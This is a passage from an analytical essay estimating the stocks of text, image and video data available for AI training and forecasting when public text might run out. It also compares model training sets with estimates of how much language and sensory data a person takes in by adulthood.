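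Dividing by YouTube's 7% share of traffic is also doubtful, because it assumes that the whole web has 14 times as much video as YouTube. Much of the other 93% goes to search engines, shops and other sites with little video. Villalobos and colleagues themselves say it is hard to argue that other platforms have more varied and useful video than YouTube does, which fits a total of one to two times YouTube's better than 14 times.

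The number of tokens assigned to each image or second makes an even larger difference:

| Tokens per image or second | Images, trillion tokens | YouTube, trillion tokens | All web video, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 28 | 410 |
| 10 | 100 | 95 | 1,350 |
| 30 | 300 | 280 | 4,060 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 2,840 | 40,600 |

At 3 tokens, images and YouTube together add about a ninth to the 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. At 30 they more than double it, and at 300 they increase it about twelvefold. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that visual data would not greatly change their forecast of when data runs out. This conclusion is stronger than the wide range suggests because training datasets have grown so fast, by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a twelvefold increase in supply would delay the shortage by less than three years, and even the largest video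 figure in the table would delay it by only about five.

However, the conversion assumes that a token of image data can replace a token of text. Photographs of courthouses, for example, would not teach a model the law. The totals measure how much visual material exists, but not how much it would improve a language model.

### Whether video is nearly unlimited

*Trends in training dataset sizes* (Villalobos and Ho, 2022) prompted a dispute on the forum LessWrong about whether the supply of visual data is limited. One reader argued that it is "nearly unbounded", while good human text is finite and probably past its peak. Someone replied that, by another user's rough calculation, video is limited too. The calculation assumed that only 1% of video is useful. The person replying thought this figure far too low, but added that even 100% would not change the conclusion much.

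The reply seems right for existing video. Omdia's figure of 280,000 years of footage is 8.8 trillion seconds, or about 265 trillion tokens at 30 tokens a second. If all of it were useful, it would equal about half the text on the indexed web. If only 1% were useful, it would provide under 3 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.

The useful share is probably somewhere in between. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 10% to 50%, which would leave 27 to 130 trillion tokens. A study of YouTube videos reported by TechSpot found that 40% are just music with no voice-over. That is consistent with a substantial discount, although some of those videos may still have informative pictures. The same study found shaky camerawork in more than half of videos and signs of editing in only 38%. Those are poor reasons to discard footage for training, since an unedited home video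 may be closer to what people ordinarily see than a studio production.

The case for an unlimited supply is stronger for video that nobody has recorded yet, because cameras can run unattended, while writing takes a person's time. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video, over 1,000 times what they estimated was on the web. However, storing and processing it would cost money, and most of it would show scenes where little happens, such as empty rooms and unchanging streets.

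The researchers estimate that astronomy and genomics have about 10¹⁸ tokens of data, around a thousand times what they estimate for text, images and video. But the data is so noisy and repetitive that they could not say whether it would help at all. Similarly, developers could record far more video than they have now, but it would add little unless it showed new places and activities.

### How much developers can use

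Privacy removes more photographs from the available supply than any other factor. PetaPixel reports that Google Images indexes 136 billion images, which is under 1% of the 14.3 trillion photographs in existence. The public share of photographs is probably even lower, since the index also includes drawings, logos and charts, but Google may leave out some public images, as it does with web pages.

| Stock | Amount | Trillion tokens, at 30 per image or second |
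|---|---|---|
| Photographs in existence | 14.3 trillion | 430 |
| Images in Google's index | 136 billion | 4 |
| YouTube footage | 8.8 trillion seconds | 265 |
| YouTube footage, if 10% to 50% is usable | 0.9 to 4.4 trillion seconds | 27 to 130 |

Images on the indexed web come to 4 trillion tokens, less than 1% of the total for its text. Even at 300 tokens an image, they would come to only 41 trillion. Images therefore add little to the text available to a developer without access to private collections, and most of the potential additional data is in video.

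Access to video depends on who owns the platform. Daoud Jackson, an analyst at Omdia, told Cyprus Mail that YouTube's content is the backbone of the video training data for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. This is an outside analyst's view, not a disclosure by Google. Google has the videos on its own servers, while another company would have to license them or copy them from YouTube. Ownership also affects access to the pictures in the 2022 platform model, since Meta owns Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Many of the pictures on WhatsApp are also in private chats.

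Some public image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images, and people who download the same dataset later get fewer of them because links stop working. Web links in general break at a rate of 2% to 16% a year, which would leave between 42% and 90% of the images available after five years. The rate for images could be different, because several of the studies behind that range followed links in academic journals and newspapers.

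Near-duplicates reduce the supply of distinct images. People take several shots of the same scene, repost one another's pictures and copy product photos from one shop to another. If each distinct picture appeared five times in Google's index, its 136 billion images would include only about 27 billion different ones. Five is the low end of the range Villalobos and colleagues assumed for sharing on social media.

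## How much data models have been trained on, and when the supply would run out

Developers have used only part of the supply so far. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of language models from 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the effective stock of public text. But datasets have been growing much faster than the stock. At one doubling every 9.5 months, they would grow eightfold and match the whole stock in less than two and a half years.

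### Text datasets since 2022

In 2022, the largest language dataset in the database behind *Trends in training dataset sizes* was Google's FLAN dataset, at 1.87 trillion words, or about 2.3 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's longer list now runs to August 2025 and includes several models trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The disclosed figures for 2026 are no higher. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion. DeepSeek's own model description gives only "more than 32T" for both. Smaller developers in South Korea and Japan used much less data. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) about 10.5 trillion, while the four stages in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) add up to 8.2 trillion.

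| Year | Model | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | FLAN (Google) | 2.3 |
| 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 1.4 |
| 2023 | Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 2 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 15 |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 18 |
| 2025 | GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | 23 |
| 2025 | Llama 4 (Meta), including images | 30 |
| 2025 | Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 36 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 33 |
| 2026 | Motif 3 | 12.5 |
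| 2026 | LLM-jp-4 | 10.5 |
| 2026 | A.X K2 | 8.2 |

Most of these totals count the tokens a model processed, so they are upper limits on the amount of distinct text. The figure for LLM-jp-4, for example, is the number of training steps multiplied by the amount of text in each step.

Small differences in the reported amount of training data mean little, because developers count in different units. Motif 3's tokeniser can merge several words into one token, and its developers calculate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any other tokeniser they compared. Epoch AI's list also seems to mix words and tokens. It gives 2 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 1.5 trillion for the 7-billion version, although Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens.

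Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. If right, that figure would change the conclusion about how much data models have been trained on. But Epoch AI lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day, and OpenAI published neither number. The larger number appears to have been calculated from computing power. Epoch AI lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for training, and dividing that by 6 and by the roughly 5 billion parameters the model uses for each token gives about 160 trillion. Such an indirect estimate can't be treated as a disclosure, and it would include any repeated passes over the same data.

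Some leading laboratories do not disclose how much data they train on. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had given no dataset size for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's list has an estimate for GPT-4 but no entry for any Gemini model or any of Anthropic's Claude models. DeepSeek gives a total but, as The Decoder points out, does not name its datasets or license sources. It is therefore hard to check the upper end of Patel's range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for leading models.

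Epoch AI says the largest public datasets are about ten times larger than the ones models train on, and gives Common Crawl's "hundreds of trillions of words" as an example. That figure probably counts repeated captures of the same pages, because the archive's distinct pages hold only about 100 trillion words. Filtering leaves even less room for training datasets to grow.

### Image and video datasets

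The largest image dataset of 2022 was Google's JFT-3B, with 3 billion images. Vision datasets grew slowly until about 2016, partly because researchers kept reusing the same ones. *Trends in training dataset sizes* found that about a third of the notable vision models in its database from 1998 to 2016 were trained on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits, or ImageNet, which has roughly one million photographs.

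| Year | Dataset or model | Billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CLIP (OpenAI) | 0.4 |
| 2021 | ALIGN (Google) | 1.6 |
| 2022 | JFT-3B (Google) | 3 |
| 2025 | DINOv3 (Meta) | 1.7 |
| 2025 | WebLI-100B (Google) | 100 |

WebLI-100B, a collection of images with accompanying text, is 33 times the size of JFT-3B. In their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that vision datasets doubled every 41.5 months. At that rate, 33-fold growth would have taken about 17 years, but Google achieved it in three or four. Fitting a new trend through WebLI-100B would be a mistake, because it is a single dataset and in the same year it appeared, Meta trained DINOv3, an image model that learns without labels, on fewer images than JFT-3B contains.

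How much further image datasets can grow depends heavily on whether developers can use private photos. WebLI-100B's 100 billion images are less than 1% of all photographs in existence, but nearly three-quarters as many as Google's index contains. A developer limited to public images might be unable to double the size of that dataset, although the index does not include everything on the web.

Video datasets remain small compared with the supply. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, on more than a million hours of footage from the internet. This is about 114 years of video, nearly six times the intake target of twenty continuous years, but only 0.04% of the footage on YouTube.

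### How fast datasets grow

Estimates of the growth in text datasets have risen with each revision:

| Estimate | Data | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Images | 1.2 times | 41.5 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Text | 1.7 times | 15.8 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Text | 2.4 times | 9.5 months |
| Epoch AI, current list | Text | 3.7 times | 6.4 months |

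The 2022 estimate relied on models going back to 1990, when datasets grew more slowly. *Trends in training dataset sizes* already noted signs of faster growth since 2014, but the sample was too small to establish this with confidence.

The newest rate, 3.7 times a year, seems too high for the largest datasets. From FLAN in September 2021 to Qwen3 in April 2025, the size of the largest dataset grew about 15-fold, or 2.1 times a year. The two rates can differ because a trend fitted to all notable models also rises when small datasets drop out, even if the largest datasets don't grow. Many of the language models on Epoch AI's list from the mid-2010s were trained on about 930,000 words, while every one from 2025 was trained on at least 3 trillion. A rate of 2.4 times a year is better for predicting when the largest dataset will match the stock.

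### How Epoch's forecast works

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues forecast the year in which the largest text dataset would equal the effective stock, based on an estimate of the stock and a projection of dataset size.

For the stock, they start with the roughly 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web and make two adjustments. To allow for quality they keep 10% to 40% of it, and to allow for repetition they multiply what is left by 3 to 5. Taking the middle of each range on a scale of factors gives

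510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The adjustments nearly cancel out. At the extremes, they would multiply the raw total by 0.3 or by 2, giving a range close to the published 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues round their central estimate to 300 trillion.

The adjusted total is close to the raw one, but it represents about 100 trillion tokens of good text that a model is trained on about four times. If the largest dataset had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, it would have reached 100 trillion in mid-2026. Developers on that path would run out of new text well before the forecast date and repeat what they had until then.

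For dataset size, Villalobos and colleagues use two projections. The historical one assumes that datasets keep growing at 2.4 times a year. The stock also grows a little, and they expect the two to meet at about 400 trillion tokens. The doubling formulas give nearly the same date:

log₂(400 / 15) = 4.7 doublings

4.7 × 9.5 months = 45 months, from April 2024 to January 2028

This projection ignores whether anyone could afford the computation. The compute-based projection starts from a forecast of the computation available for the largest training run and works out how much data would be compute-optimal. Putting the compute-optimal model size, N = D/20, into the formula for training computation, C = 6ND, gives

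C = 6D² / 20

D = √(20C / 6)

With 5 × 10²⁸ operations, D is about 4 × 10¹⁴, or 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to have that much computation in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so computation would have to grow a little over fourfold a year. Since data increases with the square root of computation, datasets would slightly more than double each year. That is close to the historical rate, which is why the two projections agree in the near term.

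Villalobos and colleagues gave the projections equal weight. The combined forecast has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

If datasets keep growing at the historical rate, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would run out in mid-2026 and one of 1,000 trillion in early 2029. The interval must therefore extend past 2029 mainly because datasets might grow more slowly. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private posts and messages could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

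### Overtraining

The compute-based projection assumes 20 tokens per parameter, and many developers use far more. If a developer overtrains by a factor of k, so that the model gets 20k tokens per parameter, the formula becomes

D = √(20kC / 6)

For the same computation, fivefold overtraining raises the data requirement by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which is about one year of growth. Hundredfold overtraining raises it tenfold, which is a little over two and a half years of growth. These shifts match the dates Villalobos and colleagues give, 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold.

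They also modelled how much overtraining would pay. In their model, a developer sells I tokens at a price P and chooses the model's size, its data and the price to maximise

I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

The term 2N is the computation needed to generate one token, so a smaller model saves money on every token sold. 6ND is the cost of training. Demand follows

I = I₀ × L^(−r) × P^(−h)

L is the part of the loss that a better model could remove, and I₀ sets the overall level of demand. The exponent r measures how strongly customers respond to quality, and h measures how strongly they respond to price. The developer's total computation for training and use is fixed.

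With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable model is close to compute-optimal. Raising h to 2 leads to about fivefold overtraining. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, overtraining increases with training compute and reaches about a hundredfold at 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The values of r and h are assumptions, so the hundredfold case shows what could be profitable under some conditions. The model also leaves out the cost of gathering data, which would rise as good text became scarce. That would make overtraining less attractive and the earliest dates less likely.

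Real models vary even more widely:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 20 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 214 | 11 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8 billion | 1,300 | 66 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5,700 | 285 |

The most heavily overtrained models do little to hasten the shortage, because they are small and use fewer tokens in total. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), designed for devices with little memory, processed 5.03 trillion tokens in its main training phase, a seventh of Qwen3's total. When the supply runs out depends on how far developers overtrain their largest models.

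The ratio is ambiguous for many of those models because they use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture-of-experts. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Its 33 trillion training tokens come to 21 per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio, or about 670 per active parameter, 34 times that ratio. The formula for C should use the active parameters, because they determine the computation for each token. But Hoffmann and colleagues found the 20-to-1 rule with models that use every parameter for every token, and there is no strong reason to expect the same ratio to be optimal for a mixture of experts.

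Once text runs short, developers have a reason to train larger models on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, this "undertraining" could at most match the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation with unlimited data, and that reaching this limit would take 100 to 1,000 times more computation. They expect undertraining to sustain progress, at a slowing pace, for three to six years. The result roughly agrees with Patel's argument about infinitely large models, since a sevenfold saving in data is equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in computation.

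### How the forecasts have held up

The first version of the forecast, from 2022, treated high-quality text separately and also covered images. Villalobos and colleagues published these median dates, with 90% intervals:

| Stock | Historical projection | Compute-based projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| All text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
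| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

The forecast for high-quality text was right about how fast datasets would grow but underestimated the stock. The 9 trillion words that the researchers counted as high-quality are about 11 trillion tokens. Meta passed this figure with Llama 3 in April 2024, within months of the predicted date. Qwen3's training data later exceeded the upper end of their interval, about 21 trillion tokens. Some of those tokens may be repeated or machine-generated, but developers had clearly found much more usable text than the estimate allowed.

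The mistake came from judging text's quality by its source. In 2022, the researchers counted text as high-quality if it had passed a human filter, such as peer review, Wikipedia editing or forum upvotes. Carefully filtered web pages later outperformed such text in training, so in 2024 Villalobos and colleagues stopped separating high-quality from low-quality sources and estimated what share of the whole web would remain after filtering.

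Including filtered web pages raised the earlier estimate of about 10 trillion tokens fivefold, and allowing for repeated use of the data raised it by a further factor of 2 to 5, to between 100 and 250 trillion. The new central estimate is somewhat higher because it also uses a new count of web pages.

The 2024 revision moved the median date for running out of text as a whole earlier, from 2032 or 2040 to 2028. The date changed because the 2022 estimate of the total stock included recorded speech that no developer could get, and because datasets were growing faster than the researchers had thought. The revision is often described as a delay from 2024 to 2028, which is fair only for high-quality text.

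The projected dates for running out of images are the least reliable. A training dataset of 3 billion images would have to double 10.5 times to reach the 2022 stock estimate of 4.36 trillion. At 41.5 months per doubling, that would take until about 2059, even if people stopped adding images. The published median of 2046 must therefore be based on faster growth or a smaller stock. Villalobos and colleagues warned that the very large datasets since 2016 might mark a new trend, and WebLI-100B is some evidence that they did. With WebLI-100B included, the record of dataset sizes also fits the compute-based date of 2038 better, although the forecast's stock includes private photographs that most developers cannot use.

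None of these dates was a prediction that progress would stop. In 2022 the researchers polled some of their colleagues at Epoch and estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040. They expected developers to find ways to use data more efficiently once it became scarce.

Disclosed datasets have fallen behind the 2024 forecast, though it is too early to judge the forecast itself. At first they followed the trend exactly. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 were 2.4 times Llama 3's 15 trillion a year earlier. Growth at that rate would have brought the largest dataset to about 130 trillion tokens by October 2026, four times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. No developer has disclosed a dataset near the 300 trillion tokens that the hundredfold overtraining scenario implied for 2025.

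DeepSeek's figure is weak evidence about the laboratories that publish nothing, since they may have more computing power and larger collections of text. But it suggests that a developer can build a strong model without a larger dataset than those of 2025. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek focused on multilingual text, selected scientific papers and the removal of automatically generated pages.

If the largest dataset today is still about 36 trillion tokens and growth resumes at 2.4 times a year, it will reach 400 trillion in mid-2029, well within the forecast's interval. If a leading laboratory already trains on 200 trillion, which Patel's range allows, its dataset would only need to double once to reach 400 trillion.

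## How much a person sees, hears and reads

The intake target for language is based on recordings of young children. The child wears a vest with a small recorder in the pocket, and software from the LENA Foundation estimates how many words adults speak nearby. *Mapping the early language environment using all-day recordings and automated analysis* (Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues, 2017) reports on 3,213 of these recordings, each 12 hours long, from 329 children aged 2 to 48 months who were learning English. The families recorded one day a month for between 6 and 38 months.

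LENA counts any adult speech within about 10 feet, whether or not the adult is talking to the child, so its count is probably higher than the amount of speech the child listens to. *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* reports that the count leaves out television and other devices. It therefore underestimates all the speech a child can hear. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year*, a study that used the system, reports that LENA agreed with human transcribers 82% of the time on which sounds were adult words.

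### From an hour to a childhood

Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* starts from 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that gives

2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

At 0.8 words per token, this is 263 million tokens, which Patel rounds to 200 million. His hourly rate is within the range reported in *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior*, which reviews 13 studies of children up to age 5. The studies' averages range from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. At those rates, a child would hear 102 to 287 million words by age 18.

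Patel's rate is probably somewhat high for childhood, partly because small children sleep more than eight hours. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* estimates that children hear about 10 million words in their first two years, while Patel's assumptions give 23 million. Citing Gilkerson's recordings, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Bigger is not always better* that children in the United States hear under 100 million words by the start of adolescence. Patel's rate would give 140 million by age 12.

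Reading can make up the difference later. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) takes a million words a month as a rough upper bound on the speech around a child, almost exactly Patel's rate. That comes to about 200 million words by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years adds over 10 million words a year and could reach 400 million in total. A child who hears little speech may get only 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by age 20 without reading.

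The difference between those two people is thirteenfold, or 3.7 doublings. That is small compared with the distance between either of them and a language model:

| Words taken in | Tokens | Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens | Effective stock of 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Frank's lower bound, age 20) | 38 million | 400,000 times; 18.6 doublings past | 8 million times; 22.9 doublings past |
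| 210 million (Patel's rate, age 18) | 263 million | 57,000 times; 15.8 doublings past | 1.1 million times; 20.1 doublings past |
| 400 million (Frank's upper bound, age 20) | 500 million | 30,000 times; 14.9 doublings past | 600,000 times; 19.2 doublings past |

At Patel's rate, Llama 3's dataset is 4.8 orders of magnitude larger than a person's intake, and the effective stock is 6.1 orders larger. Patel describes the gap between people and leading models as close to a million-fold. A gap that large would require a dataset of at least 200 trillion tokens, and no developer has disclosed one of that size. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about 137,000 times a person's intake.

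The gap is also recent. Many language models of the mid-2010s learned from about 930,000 words, which a person hears in a month at Patel's rate. Frank's 2023 comparison found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude, but he used GPT-3 and Chinchilla. Llama 3's dataset is 30 times the size he gives for GPT-3. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, calculates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Patel's rate, a person would need about a million years to hear as many words as Llama 3 processed.

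Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, while language models in 2023 trained on about as much language as a person encounters could at best continue a prompt incoherently.

### Counting sight in frames

The simplest way to count sight treats the eye as a camera. At Orhan's five frames a second, ten years of waking vision come to

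5 frames × 3,600 seconds × 16 hours × 365 days × 10 years ≈ 1.05 billion frames

Google's JFT-3B dataset has nearly three times as many images as this target, or 1.5 doublings more, and WebLI-100B is 6.6 doublings above it. At thirty frames a second, the target would be 6.3 billion images, and JFT-3B would have less than half of that.

Comparing hours of video with hours of sight avoids this problem. Ten years of waking vision come to 58,400 hours, or 6.7 years of continuous footage. Earlier comparisons used twenty continuous years, which is three times as much. With 58,400 hours as the target, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on at least 17 times as much video as needed, and YouTube holds about 42,000 times as much, or 15.4 doublings past the target.

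A billion photographs from the web show far more places and objects than a billion frames of what a child sees, most of which show the same few rooms. But the child sees each object from many angles and watches what happens when someone moves it.

### Counting sight in bytes

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the best-known argument that people take in more data than language models do. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second:

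16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

He put the training text of a large language model at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these figures, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, calculates the 20 megabytes a second from a million nerve fibres from each eye, each carrying 10 bytes a second.

Those 10 bytes are close to the most a fibre could carry. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that one optic nerve has a million fibres, each firing 50 times a second under strong stimulation and carrying about 2 bits per firing. That puts the nerve's capacity at 100 megabits a second or less, so two eyes could send at most 25 megabytes a second.

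Measurements under more natural conditions give much lower rates. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded from guinea pig retinas while showing them the kinds of motion found in natural scenes. They concluded that one retina's roughly 100,000 output cells send about 875,000 bits a second, or just under 9 bits per cell. A human retina has about ten times as many output cells, so Koch and colleagues expected it to transmit at roughly the rate of an Ethernet connection. Two human eyes would then send 2.2 megabytes a second, about a ninth of LeCun's figure. Even this may be high, because the calculation assumes that the cells send independent information.

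LeCun has since lowered his estimate, which had given the child a 50 to 1 advantage. In a later version, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes by sight, roughly the same as all the text on the internet. This implies 1.7 megabytes a second, in line with the guinea pig measurements.

The text figure in the new comparison is doubtful, though. At two bytes a token, 10¹⁴ bytes is 50 trillion tokens, which is near the size of the largest disclosed datasets but only a sixth of the effective stock. So on LeCun's current figures, a four-year-old has seen about as much data as a leading model is trained on, and much less than is available on the web.

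### Counting what people can use

Zheng and Meister instead measure how much of the incoming information affects what a person does. Their example is a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second.

Other tasks give similar rates. Contestants who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study the cube, which has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements. A record-holder who inspected it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits a second. The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's survey are 28 to 50 bits a second, for reading and for recognising objects.

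The measure excludes much by design. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not. At 10 bits a second, someone who never slept would acquire less than 4 gigabytes in 100 years. Someone awake for 16 hours a day would acquire about 0.5 gigabytes in 18 years.

The brain may learn from sights that a person could never report. Zheng and Meister answer this objection with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw orientations across a range of about 40 degrees, compared with the usual 180. If their brains adapted perfectly, they learned about 2 bits (log₂(180/40)). Such visual statistics are nearly the same everywhere in a scene, so the brain does not have to learn them separately for each point.

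The example is convincing for edges and colours, but much less so for the thousands of objects and faces that people learn to recognise. Zheng and Meister accept that learning could bypass conscious perception, but they know of no convincing account of how. Ten bits a second is best treated as a measure of what people can act on or recall, and it may underestimate what they learn.

### Why the totals differ so much

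The eye and brain discard information at every stage, so the total depends on where it is measured. *The restless brain* gives 10¹⁰ bits a second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ passing through the optic nerves and 10⁴ reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. Koch and colleagues give a much higher figure for the optic nerves.

The table applies several of these rates to 18 years of waking life and compares the totals with the size of Llama 3's training text, using LeCun's figure of two bytes per token. The last column gives the number of doublings the text would need to match the person's total, with a negative number meaning that the text is already larger.

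| Where the information is measured | Bits per second | Bytes by age 18 | Doublings required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light arriving at the retina | 10¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13.9 |
| Cone cells of one eye | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 7.6 × 10¹⁶ | 11.3 |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 figure | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 7.6 × 10¹⁵ | 8.0 |
| Optic nerves, scaled up from guinea pigs | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹¹ | −6.0 |
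| Behaviour | 10 | 4.7 × 10⁸ | −16.0 |

The totals span nine orders of magnitude. LeCun described his 10¹⁵ bytes as information that reached a four-year-old's visual cortex, but at the cortical rate in the table the total would be about 7 × 10¹⁰ bytes, some 14,000 times less.

Estimates further up the table are larger. A forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, multiplies 130 million light-sensitive cells by 10 signals a second and gets 153 petabytes (1.53 × 10¹⁷ bytes) of visual data by age 30, with no allowance for sleep. One reply to the post objects that the vast majority of this data never gets from the retina into the optic nerve. A person probably can't learn from data the brain never receives, so the first two rows of the table are poor choices for an intake target.

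Choosing among the remaining rows is harder. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) calculates how much data each experience would have to contain for a child to match a model. It assumes one experience a second for 12 hours a day, or 47 million experiences in three years. Dividing the first Llama model's 22.4 trillion bits of training data by that number gives 474 kilobits per experience. The optic nerve estimate based on guinea pigs is 37 times higher than this, and the rate at the visual cortex is 47 times lower. Whether the child or the model has had more data therefore depends on whether the signal is measured just before or just after the brain's first large reduction of it.

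Part of the disagreement comes from comparing raw pictures with text, which is already a compressed description. In the interview, Fridman suggested to LeCun that language contains more information than its byte count implies. Measuring both text and behaviour by how unpredictable they are gives a result close to a plain word count. At about 4 characters per token and 1 bit per character, Llama 3's text contains 6 × 10¹³ bits. Eighteen years at 10 bits a second are 3.8 × 10⁹ bits, so the model's total is 16,000 times as large, compared with 57,000 times when only words are counted.

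Patel's estimate falls between these: adding all the senses would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Villalobos and colleagues' rate of 30 tokens per second of video gives 11 billion tokens, at the low end of his range. Llama 3 would still have trained on about 1,300 times as many.

### Evolution as earlier training

The first explanation Frank lists for the gap is that evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects and other people at birth, or brain structures that help them learn it quickly.

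A closer estimate of the genome's size strengthens Patel's reply that it is too small to hold a trained model. The genome has about 3 billion bases, each one of four kinds, so it holds at most 2 bits per base, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is higher because it allows a whole byte per base. Zheng and Meister call even 0.8 gigabytes a vast overestimate, because only a small part of the genome encodes genes and the brain doesn't use all of those. If the genome were text at two bytes a token, it would add fewer than 400 million tokens to the person's total, and the ratio of Llama 3's tokens to the person's would fall from 57,000 to about 24,000.

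This is a good reply to the claim that people inherit the equivalent of a trained model, but a weaker reply to the claim that they inherit a better way of learning, which Patel finds more likely, because a short program can be the product of a very long search. The genome also looks less negligible next to Zheng and Meister's measure of experience, since its upper limit of 0.8 gigabytes exceeds the 0.5 gigabytes that a person takes in by age 18.

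Patel also replies that evolution might explain why a model needs trillions of tokens to learn what a child picks up early, but not why it needs so many examples to learn later skills. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors to teach them, while a model already trained on the web still needs large numbers of expert examples. The inherited learning method could explain this too, if people keep using it as adults.

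### The senses as hidden training

LeCun's calculation supports the broader view that people learn most of what they know by watching and handling things, and that language leaves out too much about the world to replace this experience. He expects video's repetitiveness to help, because a system that learns by predicting what comes next needs regular patterns.

Blind people are the main evidence against measuring sensory data in bytes. By the forum post's estimate, sight supplies about 900 times as much data as hearing, so if learning depended on the number of bytes, someone blind from birth should know far less about the world than a sighted person. Patel points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and concludes that human intelligence doesn't come from billions of sensory tokens.

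The abilities of blind and deaf people show only that neither sight nor hearing is essential on its own, not that a mind could do without all the senses. Blind people still hear, touch and move, and deaf people still see. Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That may be true of some, but a child in a signing family sees sentences all day, much as a hearing child hears them. Frank's lower bound of 30 million words better supports the same point.

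LeCun and Patel are also talking about different abilities. LeCun's examples are physical, such as a 17-year-old learning to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old clearing the table and filling the dishwasher. Patel's point about blindness concerns general intelligence, and he also uses the driving example to show how little practice people need. A system could quite possibly learn to reason about contracts from text and still need a great deal of video, or a body, to learn to load a dishwasher. The number of words a person hears and reads in childhood is the more relevant target for reasoning about contracts, while hours of sight are more relevant for loading a dishwasher.

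### Choosing what to look at

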